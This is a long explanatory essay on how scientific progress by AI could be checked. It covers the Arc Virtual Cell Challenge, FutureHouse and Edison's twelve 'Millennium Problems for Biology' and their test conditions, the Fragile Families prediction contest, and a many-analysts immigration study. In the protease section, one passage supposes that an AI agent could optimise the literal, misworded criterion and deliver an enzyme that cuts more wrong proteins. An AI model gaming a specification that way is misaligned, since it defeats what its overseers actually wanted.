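Arc Institute acknowledged in *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) that a narrow score encourages teams to optimise for the measure instead of the biology. It switched to six measures and set a harder task. Teams had to predict the effects of turning down genes in cell types for which Arc gave them only measurements of the cells in their normal state. They could also use any other data.

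Illumina (2026), a maker of DNA sequencing machines, announced in November that its AI laboratory had won. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives its score as 0.4399, well ahead of the 0.3348 of two independent researchers who used only public data. Both teams started from experiments on other kinds of cell and adjusted the results to fit the new cells. They had plenty of data to use, since 298 of the 300 genes in the test already appeared in data from two other cell lines.

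Arc's own analysis, as DeepTech reports it, found that the models missed much of what makes each kind of cell different. When researchers turned down the same gene in different cells, the measured responses had a similarity of 0.55, while the responses predicted by the ten leading models in the validation stage had similarities between 0.77 and 0.89. The models also predicted too many changes. A typical experiment in that stage significantly changed 22 to 44 genes, while Illumina's model typically predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said that current models don't add much to what researchers would learn by looking up the measured result from another cell line.

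How a team generated individual cells could also affect its ranking. Two teams that predicted the same average changes could differ by 0.004 points for this reason, and only about 0.002 points separated third place from fourth.

A model released after the contest did somewhat better against a simple average. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on data from more than 564 million cells. Across 32 held-out tests, it recovered 49% of the signal that a model could in principle recover. Predicting the average response recovered 33%, and the best comparable published model recovered 31%.

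Wang and colleagues also used the model to choose compounds that might make thyroid cancer cells easier for engineered immune cells to recognise, then tested them in the laboratory. Some worked, and the immune cells killed more of the cancer cells, though the effect varied between cell lines. The researchers could measure directly whether more cancer cells had died, so this test did not require agreement on how to compare two patterns of gene activity.

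## Twelve proposed Millennium Problems for biology

In September 2026, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI for scientific research, and Edison Scientific, an AI company that grew out of it, published *The Millennium Problems for Biology*. They chose the problems because a laboratory could check the answers about as directly as researchers can count dead cancer cells, which doesn't require them to agree on a score first. Each of the twelve entries states an aim in one sentence, then lists the conditions that a solution must meet.

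### From prize problems to laboratory tests

Samuel Rodriques, who works at both organisations, announced the list on 19 September in a post that began with the progress in mathematics. An OpenAI model had just presented a possible solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium Problems, after which the biology list is named. Mathematicians were speculating about which problem AI might solve next (Bischoff, *Which million-dollar math problem could AI solve next?*). Rodriques called the biology list "the last reasonable eval for AI in biology", according to *No. 027*, an issue of the newsletter The Hallway Track (Torres, 2026). An eval is a test of what an AI system can do. He included only problems whose solutions a standard laboratory could check within days to weeks against an objective, measurable endpoint.

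The Clay Institute didn't have to write tests of this kind because mathematicians already agree on what a proof is. Its rules require a published solution, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Biologists have no such common standard, so each problem on their list needs its own test. In *Tackling the great challenges in biology*, Hunter (2017) suggested that a "Millennium Prize" could inspire biologists, but warned that defining the problems would be the first difficulty.

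The first nine of the twelve are:

| Problem | Aim | One of the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Origins of life | Get living cells to emerge from simple chemicals | The cells multiply a millionfold |
| 2. Cryopreservation | Freeze live adult mice and revive them | At least 24 hours frozen, and more than 99% recover |
| 3. Reverse translatase | Make an enzyme that reads a protein and writes its sequence as RNA or DNA | At least 90% accuracy on at least 100 random sequences |
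| 4. Rubisco | Improve the enzyme with which plants capture carbon dioxide | As fast as maize's version and as selective as a red alga's |
| 5. Quadruplet cell | Make a cell that reads its genes four letters at a time instead of three | No detectable three-letter reading |
| 6. Limb regeneration | Get adult mice to regrow lost limbs | Observers can't tell which limb is new |
| 7. Gene therapies from bacteria | Grow the viruses used in gene therapy in bacteria instead of mammalian cells | Virus particles about as infectious as the usual ones |
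| 8. Programmable proteases | Design enzymes on demand that cut a chosen protein at a chosen place | Success at more than 80% of 20 sites |
| 9. Cell-penetrating binders | Design proteins that enter living cells and attach to a chosen target | Success with 80% of 20 targets |

None of these nine problems is to find a cure for a particular disease. An earlier Progress Forum post, *a catalog of big visions for biology*, says goals of this kind are scarce because most funding goes to specific diseases.

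### Cutting a protein at 20 chosen sites

A protease is an enzyme that cuts proteins. Laboratories often use TEV protease, from a plant virus, which cuts at a particular run of seven amino acids. Biologists would like to order an enzyme for any site they choose. If the list had asked only for that, a team could have picked an easy site, tested thousands of enzymes and announced the one that worked. The conditions rule this out:

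| Condition | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Someone fixes 20 sites in advance (preregistration), and the designers don't know them beforehand | Choosing easy sites, or forgetting the failures |
| More than 80% of the designs succeed | Passing on a few lucky hits |
| The designs are due within 24 hours | Months of expert work on each site |
| No laboratory work before the test, except to make the designed proteins | Screening many candidates, or evolving one in the laboratory |
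| The enzyme cuts a natural, folded protein inside living cells | Success only on loose fragments in a test tube |

"More than 80%" of 20 means at least 17. A method that works at half of all sites would reach 17 by luck about once in 780 tests, and one that works at 60% would do so about once in 63. A method that works at 90% of sites would still fail the test 13% of the time. The threshold is therefore strict, and probably strict enough, since few teams could run the test hundreds of times.

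The conditions leave at least one gap, because they don't limit the number of designs per site. If only one in ten of a team's designs works but it may submit 20 for each site, it has an 88% chance of at least one success at each, and the test becomes the screening that the rules were meant to exclude. The conditions also require "catalytic efficiency and proteome-wide off-target cleavage similar to or greater than" those of widely used proteases. Off-target cleavage means cutting the wrong proteins, so, as worded, an enzyme that did more of it would qualify. The intended meaning is obvious, as it usually was when Erdős misworded a problem, but an AI agent that optimised for the literal text might not produce what biologists wanted.

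### Four legs that look alike

For limb regeneration, the word "adult" rules out results that depend on very young animals' greater ability to heal, and "wild type" rules out mice genetically altered to heal better. The regrowth must also be reproducible, so regrowth in a single mouse isn't enough.

A mouse can learn to get around on three legs, so walking doesn't prove that it has regrown a working limb. To meet the conditions, treated mice must perform indistinguishably from control mice on a standard set of movement tests, and the new limb must have normal sensation. Finally, observers who don't know which limb is new must try to identify it, since knowing could lead them to overlook a real defect or see one that isn't there.

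A new limb can pass as "indistinguishable" more easily in a small experiment. An observer guessing at random among four limbs is right a quarter of the time. Suppose the new limb is slightly odd, and a good observer picks it out half the time. With ten mice, the observer needs at least six correct answers for the chance of doing that well by guessing to fall below 5%, and will get that many only 38% of the time. With 40 mice, the observer needs at least 16 and will get them 92% of the time. The conditions don't set a minimum number of mice, so a team could pass with an imperfect limb by testing only a few.

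### A millionfold more cells

Solving the origin-of-life problem requires cells based on RNA and protein to emerge unassisted from a plausible mixture of early chemicals. Any compartment with a boundary counts as a cell. The cells have to become at least a million times more abundant, which takes about 20 doublings.

Oily droplets can split without being alive, but this condition excludes most of them. If droplets divided without making new material, after 20 divisions each would have about a millionth of the original volume and a hundredth of the original width. The conditions explicitly exclude cells that keep shrinking, and require that division could plausibly continue indefinitely.

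The cells must also carry heritable information that helps to determine what they are made of. Without this requirement, a spreading chemical reaction might count as life. If the presence of heritable information is "ambiguous or controversial", the solution fails by default. Biologists could argue for decades about whether a strange droplet has heredity, and this rule ends the argument by placing the burden of proof on whoever made the droplet. The rule makes it less likely that a false solution is accepted but more likely that a real one is rejected, since a genuine form of heredity unlike any we know would probably be controversial too.

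Experts would still have to judge whether the starting mixture and the energy source were plausible for the early Earth, which no instrument can measure. The time limit may also be hard to meet. Twenty generations take 20 days at one generation a day, but nearly five months at one a week.

### What one check would cost

The DNA needed to make twenty proteases of 300 amino acids each would cost roughly $1,800 to $3,600. That is 18,000 bases at about $0.10 to $0.20 each, the price given in *Josie's List of Bio Problems that need solving* (2026) by Josie Zayner, a biologist who works on producing embryos in large numbers. The other costs in this estimate are based on assumptions. Two scientists working for four weeks would cost $32,000 at the $800 a day used earlier for an expert's time. Sixty mass spectrometer runs, to see which other proteins the enzymes cut, might cost $300 each, or $18,000.

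The estimate for the limbs assumes 40 treated mice and 40 controls at $40 each, $1,300 for housing, and one scientist for twelve weeks. The estimate for the origin of life assumes one scientist for six weeks and one generation of cells a day.

| Check | Time | Animals | Equipment | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteases | 4 weeks | None | Cell culture, mass spectrometer | $53,000 |
| Limb regeneration | 12 weeks, if limbs regrow in about two months | 80 mice | Operating and behaviour-testing equipment | $53,000 |
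| Origin of life | 6 weeks | None | Microscopes, chemical analysis | $24,000 |
| The shorter Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 5 hours | None | One large computer | $25, at $5 an hour |

These figures could easily be off by a factor of three, and they exclude equipment, which most large laboratories already have. Even so, the biological checks cost about a thousand times as much as checking one of the longest proofs of the year. Salaries make up most of the cost, so cheaper DNA or mice would save little, though laboratory robots might save more.

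Some checks would need many more animals. A team would have to revive 299 frozen mice in a row without a death to be 95% confident that more than 99% survive.

For several problems, the attempt costs more than the check. The bacterium *E. coli* has about 4.6 million bases, and rewriting its genes in four-letter codons would bring the total to about 6 million. At Zayner's prices, the DNA alone would cost $0.6 million to $1.2 million, before anyone knew whether the cell would live. The protease and binder problems are the closest to mathematics, because a model can produce a complete attempt in a day without lab work. AI companies will probably make their earliest claims on these problems.

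### When an experiment fails

Lean rejects a bad proof at a particular line, and gives the same result whenever anyone reruns the file. The theorem may still be true, but the author knows that the proof as written doesn't work. But when an enzyme fails to cut its target, the enzyme's design may be wrong, the cells may have been unhealthy, or someone may have added too little of a chemical.

These accidents are common. Codon's *AI for Science*, a newsletter essay from early 2023, reports that when twenty scientists each measure out ten microlitres of liquid, their precision is off by about 5.7%. Two laboratories, in Boston and Berkeley, took a year to work out why the same written procedure gave them different results.

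Suppose a new design has an even chance of being good, and a laboratory's experiments wrongly fail 30% of good designs. After one failure, the chance that the design is good is still 23%. Three failures lower it to under 3%, but only if the causes of false failures are independent. If all three experiments used the same bad batch of cells, the last two add almost no evidence.

Laboratory errors could also change the verdict on the proteases. A method that works at 95% of sites should pass the test 98% of the time, but if errors spoil one in ten of the good results, it will pass only about 67% of the time. Researchers can guard against this by testing the new design alongside something known to work. The Rubisco problem requires such controls, so researchers must measure the maize and algal enzymes in the same assays as the candidate. If maize Rubisco looks slower than expected, the fault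 is probably in the assay.

Journals also seldom publish experiments that didn't work, so other laboratories repeat them. Codon quotes Rodriques, then at the Francis Crick Institute in London, calling the biomedical literature "unreliable by commission" and "unreliable by omission". These problems may help explain why he later built a list around results that a laboratory can confirm for itself.

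### Zayner's list of needs

Three days after Rodriques's announcement, Zayner published a rival list subtitled *Bio "Millenium" Problems*. Zayner names ten needs and two runners-up and explains why each matters, but not how to judge a solution.

Several of Zayner's problems concern tools: better ways to manufacture drugs in living cells, genome sequencing for under $1, DNA made millions of bases at a time, non-invasive brain recording over millions of channels, and a plentiful supply of embryos. Others involve new organisms, such as crops with fewer copies of their genome, an animal with only one copy, and a laboratory mammal that represents humans better than mice do. The list also includes artificial wombs, gene therapy without viruses, a cell built from scratch, and an understanding of polygenic traits, which depend on many genes.

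Some entries nearly specify a test for success. Anyone could check a claim of sequencing for under $1, and Zayner says an artificial womb should take an embryo from IVF through gestation outside a living animal, not just keep it growing for a few days. "Understand polygenic traits" is much harder to test. In the comments, Bryan Bishop objected that changing one or a few genes can alter such traits dramatically. That could be true without anyone understanding how the thousands of other genes contribute, and the list has no criterion for deciding whether such a change would count as a solution.

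The vaguer list has an advantage in gene therapy. Edison Scientific and FutureHouse ask for AAV and lentivirus, two viruses commonly used to deliver genes, to be made in bacteria, which might make treatment cheaper. Zayner points out that AAV carries only a small amount of DNA and that some patients already have antibodies to it. Making the virus in bacteria would solve neither problem. A therapy without viruses might solve both, but it wouldn't count as a solution on the Edison Scientific and FutureHouse list. An exact test has to specify what to measure, and it may specify the wrong thing.

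Zayner also complains that most diseases people have cured in mice have no relevance to humans. The two Edison problems that use live animals both use mice. These problems are cheap and quick to test, but regrowing a mouse's leg wouldn't show that a person could regrow one.

### Frozen kidneys

The clearest progress related to the list so far is in cryopreservation, and it came from a research centre already working on the subject. ATP-BIO's *Landmark Study Demonstrates First Successful Long-Term Cryopreservation and Nanowarming of Human-Scale Kidneys* (2026), a press release of 15 October, announced that researchers had stored human-sized kidneys at very low temperature and rewarmed them. In nanowarming, researchers fill an organ's blood vessels with tiny magnetic particles and heat the particles with a changing magnetic field. This warms the organ quickly and evenly, so it is less likely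 to crack or form ice.

A human kidney weighs several times as much as a mouse, so size alone shouldn't prevent someone from freezing a mouse. But a mouse's brain, heart, lungs and other organs take up protective chemicals at different rates, and all of them have to recover without permanent damage. The kidney result is progress towards solving the problem, but it doesn't meet any of the conditions.

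### Making something and explaining something

Solving any of the nine problems in the table means making something or getting something to happen. This makes solutions easier to check, because a laboratory can test an enzyme or a mouse without knowing why it works. Even an enzyme found in nature would count as a solution to the Rubisco problem. The winning team might not understand why its enzyme works, just as mathematicians might not understand a proof of the Riemann hypothesis when it first appears.

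Other biologists want lists that put more weight on understanding. Columbia University's *It's Time to Teach AI Some Biology* reports that Andrea Califano, who models cancer there, published 15 problems for AI in the journal *Cell*, inspired by Hilbert's list of 1900. Califano wants AI researchers to test their models on questions that matter more to biology. Dehghani, who also takes Hilbert as a model, thinks the central question is how a great many molecular interactions produce a working cell that maintains itself and adapts. The International Society for Computational Biology invited proposals for 30 grand challenges until 1 December. Its *Call for Grand Challenges in Computational Biology* asks for questions that are fundamental, open, transformative and actionable, but these criteria don't cover how to recognise an answer.

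The origin of life shows the difference. If a laboratory produced cells from simple chemicals, biologists would know one way that life could have begun, but not whether it did begin that way. The Simons Foundation's *Critical Questions Concerning the Origins of Life* includes questions about when life could have started on Earth, what its earliest traces are, and how the genetic code arose. Researchers would have to look for the answers in old rocks and in comparisons of living species, and the evidence may no longer exist.

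The genetic code raises a similar difficulty. Cells read genes in three-letter codons, most of which stand for an amino acid. According to one theory, evolution arranged the code so that a misread letter usually does little harm, because similar codons stand for similar amino acids. Miyachi and Ichihashi (2026), in *Experimental verification of the error minimization theory using non-standard genetic codes*, built artificial codes in the test tube and found no support for the theory. But they could test only some of the possible codes, outside living cells, so the theory might still hold for other codes or over millions of years of evolution. Building a cell that reads four-letter codons would show that life can use a different code without explaining why it uses this one.

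Making something can still help to explain it. Some biologists think the chemistry itself prevents Rubisco from being both very fast and very selective. An enzyme that passed the test would prove them wrong, no matter who or what designed it. Explanations can also come first, and *On the Role of Theory in Biology* (Aghayeva, 2026) argues from the history of the subject that theory has led biologists to discoveries as well as helping them organize findings afterwards.

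Lists of either kind can miss the most important work. *What is the question?* compares five leading problems that biologists named in 1997 with the biggest discoveries of the 25 years to 2015, as chosen that year. The 1997 list begins with the origin of life and includes gene regulation and protein structure prediction. The discoveries include Dolly the cloned sheep, stem cells made from mature skin cells, and RNA interference, which cells use to silence genes. Someone could have written a test for Dolly or the stem cells years in advance, but not for RNA interference, because nobody knew it existed.

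Biologists' reactions to another AI result that September suggest that many care more about explanation. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences and found an enzyme system with repeats like those of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by a biologist who said that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had already found the pattern.

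*What is biology research for?* (Blekhman, 2026) argues that biologists need to answer that question before they decide how to respond to AI-written papers. If the purpose is to gain new abilities, the Edison list is a good guide to progress. If it is to understand living things, Anthropic's enzyme system is a harder case than any of the nine problems. The company's scientists didn't yet know what the system did when it was announced, so they couldn't have said in advance which measurement would determine its function.

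## Social science: a prediction contest and analysts who disagree

Unlike the biology list from Edison Scientific and FutureHouse, which has a laboratory test for every problem, the list that social scientists drew up in 2010 had no tests. In 2017, a group of sociologists ran a prediction contest with an exact question and a strict check. Hundreds of researchers entered, but none predicted the outcomes well.

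### Harvard's list of hard problems

On 10 April 2010, Harvard University held a symposium to name the hardest problems in social science. The idea came from Nicholas Nash, a former student who worked in investment and admired Hilbert's 1900 list of mathematical problems. Stephen Kosslyn, then Harvard's dean of social science, told the Harvard Gazette (2010) that Hilbert's approach applied as well to the social sciences as it had to mathematics.

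The organisers asked members of the university to nominate "big thinkers" and searched citation indexes and lists of influential scholars. They sent more than 30 invitations, and twelve people accepted. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Hard Problems in Social Science*, these twelve and Kosslyn produced 33 problems. Harvard Magazine's *Scholars from Harvard and beyond address "hard problems" in the social sciences* describes the problems the speakers chose. The sociologist Ann Swidler asked how societies create institutions and restore damaged ones. Among the economists, Emily Oster asked how to get people to look after their health, Claudia Goldin asked why women still earn less than men, and Roland Fryer asked how to close the gap in school achievement between Black and white Americans.

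Goldin said that when choosing problems, the speakers had thought of hard ones, then realised they would have to know something about the subject, "so then we threw away that hard problem and we took our research". She had really wanted to discuss how and why social norms change.

The public then rated each problem for importance and difficulty, and the organisers added ten problems that people had suggested online. Harvard Magazine's *Public input revises a list of important “hard problems” in the social sciences* (2011) reports that voters considered world peace the most important. An analyst also ranked the list by doubling each problem's importance and subtracting its difficulty, because Richard Zeckhauser, one of the speakers, had argued that extreme difficulty should count against a problem. Fryer's question came first in that ranking. The votes are weak evidence of public opinion,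 since each problem got only about 300 ratings, mostly from people who had found the project on Facebook.

Critics soon noticed that the organisers hadn't defined what counted as a problem. A post on a political economy blog, *Hard Problems in Social Science* (2010), complained that many speakers had named social problems instead of scientific ones. The list included the pay gap, for example, but didn't specify whether solving it meant explaining it or closing it, which a government might do without anyone learning the cause. The blogger Dienekes, in *hard problems in social science* (2010), thought the comparison with Hilbert failed because people know when someone has solved one of Hilbert's problems but may never agree that someone has solved one in social science.

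The wording was often vague too. In February 2011 the journal Nature printed a top-ten list, which the blog post *Laws of nature?* (2011) reproduced. Number six was "How can we understand the human capacity to create and articulate knowledge?" The bloggers couldn't tell whether this was about anatomy, learning, culture or something else.

There is little sign that later researchers organised their work around the list. The publisher's page for Nature's report, Giles (2011), *Social science lines up its biggest challenges*, shows five papers that cite it, three on health and two on primatology, with none after 2017. One of them introduces a top ten for primatologists. Such counts can miss papers, and economists did continue to study the pay gap. Goldin won a Nobel prize in 2023 for her work on women in the labour market, but she had begun that work decades before the symposium, and the list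 recorded what was already under way.

### A contest to predict children's lives

The questions in the Fragile Families Challenge were much narrower. Its data came from a study that has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, most of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the families when each child was born and again at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They also tested the children, visited their homes and questioned their teachers.

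In 2017 the researchers had collected the answers from age 15 but not yet released them, just as CASP's laboratories have structures they haven't yet published. The organisers gave entrants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9. They chose six outcomes at age 15:

- the child's average school grade
- the child's grit, a measure of perseverance
- whether the family had been evicted
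- whether it had suffered material hardship, such as hunger or unpaid bills
- whether the main carer had lost a job
- whether the main carer had taken part in job training

Entrants also received these outcomes for half the families to train their models. The organisers held out the rest, using part for a public leaderboard and part for the final score. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* that 160 teams submitted valid entries.

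The final score, R² on held-out data, compares a model's errors with those of someone who gives the same guess for every family, namely the average in the training data:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors / sum of the squared errors from guessing the training average)

A perfect model scores 1. One that does no better than the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Here is an invented example with three children and a training average of 3.0:

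| Actual grade | Squared error of the average | Model's prediction | Squared error of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.00 | 2.9 | 0.81 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 3.0 | 0.00 |
| 4.0 | 1.00 | 3.1 | 0.81 |
| Total | 2.00 | | 1.62 |

The model's R² is 1 − 1.62/2.00, or 0.19. Its predictions ranked the children correctly but stayed close to the average, so they would be of little use to a school trying to find the child with a 2.0.

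The best real score for grades was also 0.19. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports best scores of 0.23 for material hardship and 0.03 for job loss. At 0.19, a model's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) is only 10% smaller than the error from always guessing the average. At 0.03, it is less than 2% smaller.

The organisers also had an expert build a simple model with four variables. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth. The fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age 9. The best entries could draw on thousands of variables, and many used machine learning, but they were only somewhat better than this model. Many other entries were worse than it.

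The teams tended to mispredict the same families. For each outcome, even the two most different entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth, so combining entries didn't help much. Rare events were especially hard to predict. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV)* reports that 6% of families in the training data had been evicted. A prediction that no family would be evicted would therefore be right about 94% of the time but miss every eviction.

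The Challenge had most of what Harvard's list lacked. The questions were exact, the data were digital, and a computer could score an entry in moments. With a good check, the organisers could rule out one weak team or method as the cause of the poor predictions, but they couldn't make the outcomes predictable.

### Why the predictions were weak

Sara McLanahan, who led the study of the families, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories are missing some important variables. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) investigated further in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewing 73 people in 40 of the families. They chose many children whose grades were far above or below the best model's prediction.

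Lundberg and colleagues divide a model's expected squared error into two parts. Children whose records are identical up to age 9 will still have different grades at 15, and no model that has only those records can tell them apart. They call this irreducible error. A model may also misjudge the average grade of such a group, which they call learning error. Data on more families would reduce only learning error. More variables could reduce irreducible error, but they would also split the families into smaller groups, whose averages are harder to learn.

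The interviews suggested why children with similar records ended up with different grades:

| Child | Predicted grade | Actual grade | What the interview suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles | 3.15 | 1.75 | For one term he attended online school from the basement, where he played video games |
| Lola | 3.04 | 3.75 | A neighbour got her ready for school, and relatives gave her family a home and a job |
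| Hennessey | 2.71 | 1.25 | Her relationship with her mother was far worse than the survey's lowest answer, "not very close" |

When Charles was nine, nobody could have measured his term in the basement. But a longer survey might have asked about Lola's neighbour, and a better question might have captured how bad things were between Hennessey and her mother.

These explanations are plausible but untested. The main interviewer didn't know the child's predicted or actual grade, and so was less tempted to look for a story that fitted. But most lives contain some event that could explain a bad year, and some children do well after similar events. The interviews can't show how much of the total error comes from each source.

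Learning error would be large in any case. With 12,942 yes-or-no variables, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed only single-variable effects and interactions between pairs, there would still be 500,500 numbers to estimate from 2,121 families.

By 2020, researchers had published more than 750 papers based on the same study, and they presumably believed they understood children's lives better as a result. Salganik and colleagues offer three ways to reconcile this belief with the poor predictions. Social scientists may understand children's lives less well than they thought, prediction may be a poor measure of understanding, or their understanding may be correct but incomplete because it lacks a theory of why lives are hard to predict.

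A simple calculation gives some support to the view that prediction is a poor measure. Suppose a tutoring programme raises children's grades by 0.2 points, half of them take part, and grades otherwise have a standard deviation of 0.7. Knowing who took part would explain only 2% of the variation in grades (an R² of 0.02), so it would barely help predict a particular child's grade, even though the programme could be well worth paying for.

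### Later contests and language models

The six outcomes might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds…*, trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes from the same study. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

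Some outcomes were much easier to predict. The winning R² was 0.53 for household income and 0.62 for the child's height, but a one-variable model did equally well on income, and a model using only the child's sex and height percentile at age 9 nearly matched the winner on height. Across all 484 outcomes, the median gain over a one-variable model was 0.01. These results come from half the families, because Cantrell and colleagues are saving the other half for a final test. They also used only standard machine-learning methods, without language models.

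In PreFer, a Dutch contest, entrants had to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child, by birth or adoption, between 2021 and 2023. They could use a detailed survey or government registers covering about six million people. One team converted the registers into plain-text accounts of each person's records, which *The Book of Life approach* (2025) calls books of life, and trained a language model on them.

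Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, scored entries with F1. This combines precision, the share of predicted parents who did have a child, with recall, the share of actual parents whom the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Registers, language model | 0.57 |
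| Registers, best entry (decision trees) | 0.59 |
| Survey, only people's stated plans to have children | 0.64 |
| Survey, best entry (decision trees) | 0.76 |

The best survey entry had a precision of 91% but a recall of 66%, so it missed about a third of the people who had a child. The scores for the two sources aren't directly comparable, partly because births were more common in the survey sample. But when Sivak and colleagues tested the best model from each source on the same people, the survey model made smaller errors than the one based on millions of tax and employment records, although it had learned from fewer than 1,000 people. The survey had asked people whether they wanted a child, and their answers were more useful for prediction than the records.

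Biology also limits how accurate predictions can be. Couples trying for a child may conceive in the first month or the thirtieth, and pregnancies and contraception sometimes fail. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which these were the only sources of chance. Even a model given everyone's plans would have scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey data. The real limit is probably lower, because people also change their minds, lose jobs and separate. The best entry still scored well below that range, so better data or methods could help.

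PreFer's entries date from 2024, so they don't show what current language models could do. Newer systems such as *LifeSentence* (2026), which adapts an existing language model to life histories from surveys, might do better. A stronger model might also make better use of books of life, since it has already learned a great deal about people in training. But it couldn't have predicted from data on Charles at age 9 that he would spend a term in the basement. In mathematics, a new model may solve a problem that an earlier one couldn't, even with no new information, but predicting a life more accurately may require facts that nobody recorded or that don't exist yet.

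### Why causes are harder to check

Anyone can check a forecast by waiting. A claim about a cause is harder to check because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can observe both for the same person. If a family receives help with the rent and stays in its home, a researcher can't see whether it would have been evicted without the help. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that prediction alone can be a poor way to reason about what an action would do.

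In an experiment, researchers can give help to some families at random and compare the average results. But they can't randomly assign wars, governments or levels of immigration to countries, so they look for patterns in existing records. They then try to adjust for other differences between the countries, but it's hard to know which ones to adjust for.

At the Harvard symposium, the political scientist Gary King gave the example of a company accused of paying Black employees less. Suppose it has 100 mailroom workers, 99 of them Black, who each earn $30,000, and 100 managers, 99 of them white, who each earn $150,000. One analyst compares all the employees and finds that white staff earn $117,600 more on average. Another compares only people in the same job and finds no gap.

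Both calculations are correct. If the company keeps Black employees out of management, adjusting for job hides the discrimination it is accused of. The salary records can't show whether the company does this, so the analysts need to know how people got their jobs. King thought the same problem made it hard to find out whether ethnic diversity causes civil war or democracy reduces conflict.

Another speaker, James Fowler, described a similar problem involving friendship. If a heavy drinker's friends also drink heavily, they may have influenced that person, or the person may have chosen friends who already drank. Both explanations would produce the same pattern in a survey but call for different policies. A model could predict drinking accurately from friendships without showing which explanation is right.

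### One hypothesis and 73 teams

Social scientists have long argued about whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. One theory is that people don't want to pay for benefits that go to newcomers. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration has this effect. Every team had the same immigration figures for each country and the same international surveys, which asked people whether the government should be responsible for things such as health care, pensions and jobs.

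The teams decided for themselves how to analyse the data. They had to choose which countries and years to include, for example, and whether to look at the number of immigrants or at how fast it was changing. They also had to decide which other differences between countries to adjust for, as in King's company. Between them they reported results from 1,253 statistical models:

| Result | Share of models |
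|---|---|
| More immigration goes with less support for welfare | 25% |
| More immigration goes with more support | 17% |
| No clear effect in either direction | 58% |

Here "clear" means statistically significant, meaning unlikely to arise by chance if there were no effect. About 60% of the teams rejected the hypothesis, about a quarter supported it, and the rest concluded that these data couldn't test it.

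Breznau and colleagues found that the researchers' expertise and earlier opinions about immigration explained hardly any of the spread. Even after the organisers coded every decision they could identify in each team's work, more than 95% of the variation in the teams' numerical results remained unexplained. So the disagreement doesn't seem to come mainly from incompetence or from researchers finding what they wanted to find.

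The teams may have agreed more than the table suggests. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) replied that the estimated effects were consistently small, whether positive or negative. Two teams can disagree about whether an effect is statistically significant even when their estimates are nearly the same. A policymaker could reasonably conclude that immigration had no large effect on support for welfare in these data, even though the teams disagreed about whether it had any effect.

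Most readers of social science see only one team's answer to a question like this, and can't know what the other 72 would have found. Historians who read the same documents also disagree about the causes of the First World War. But these teams were testing a specific claim with numbers, which is about as exact as questions about society usually get.

Held-out data wouldn't have shown which team was right about the effect of immigration. The organisers could have kept back some survey answers and scored each team on how well it predicted them, but the winner might have relied on age, income and past opinions without getting that effect right. Simply asking an AI model for another thousand analyses wouldn't help either. They would show how much the answer depends on the analyst's choices, but somebody would still have to argue for some choices over others.

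### What AI can reproduce

People often say that someone has "replicated" a study when they mean quite different things:

| Task | What it can find | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Run the original code on the original data | Missing files, coding errors, misreported numbers | Whether the analysis was sensible |
| Repeat the study on new people | Results that arose by chance or apply only to the first group | Why the result occurs |
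| Establish a cause | Whether changing one thing changes another | Whether it would do so elsewhere or later |

AI has made the most progress on the first task. Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) built CORE-Bench from 90 published papers in computer science, social science and medicine. An AI agent receives a paper's code and data and must get the code running and answer questions about the results. In 2024 the best agent succeeded on 21% of the tasks at the hardest level. In December 2025, Kapoor declared the benchmark solved, reporting that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95% after people corrected errors in the grading.

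This could save a lot of routine work, since even people with the original code don't always get the original numbers. Before testing the immigration hypothesis, Breznau's teams tried to reproduce an earlier paper on the same subject. According to *The reliability of replications* (Breznau and colleagues, 2025), teams with the original code matched the earlier paper's results in direction and significance about 96% of the time, but to two decimal places only about 77% of the time.

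Checking an analysis requires judging whether it makes sense as well as running it. In *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science*, Brodeur and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that checked published papers. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some let ChatGPT lead with minimal guidance. The teams without AI reproduced results 57 percentage points more often than the AI-led teams and found about one more major error per team. The models were older than Opus 4.5, so the gap in reproducing results has probably shrunk or disappeared. It's less clear how much better newer models are at noticing that an analysis makes no sense.

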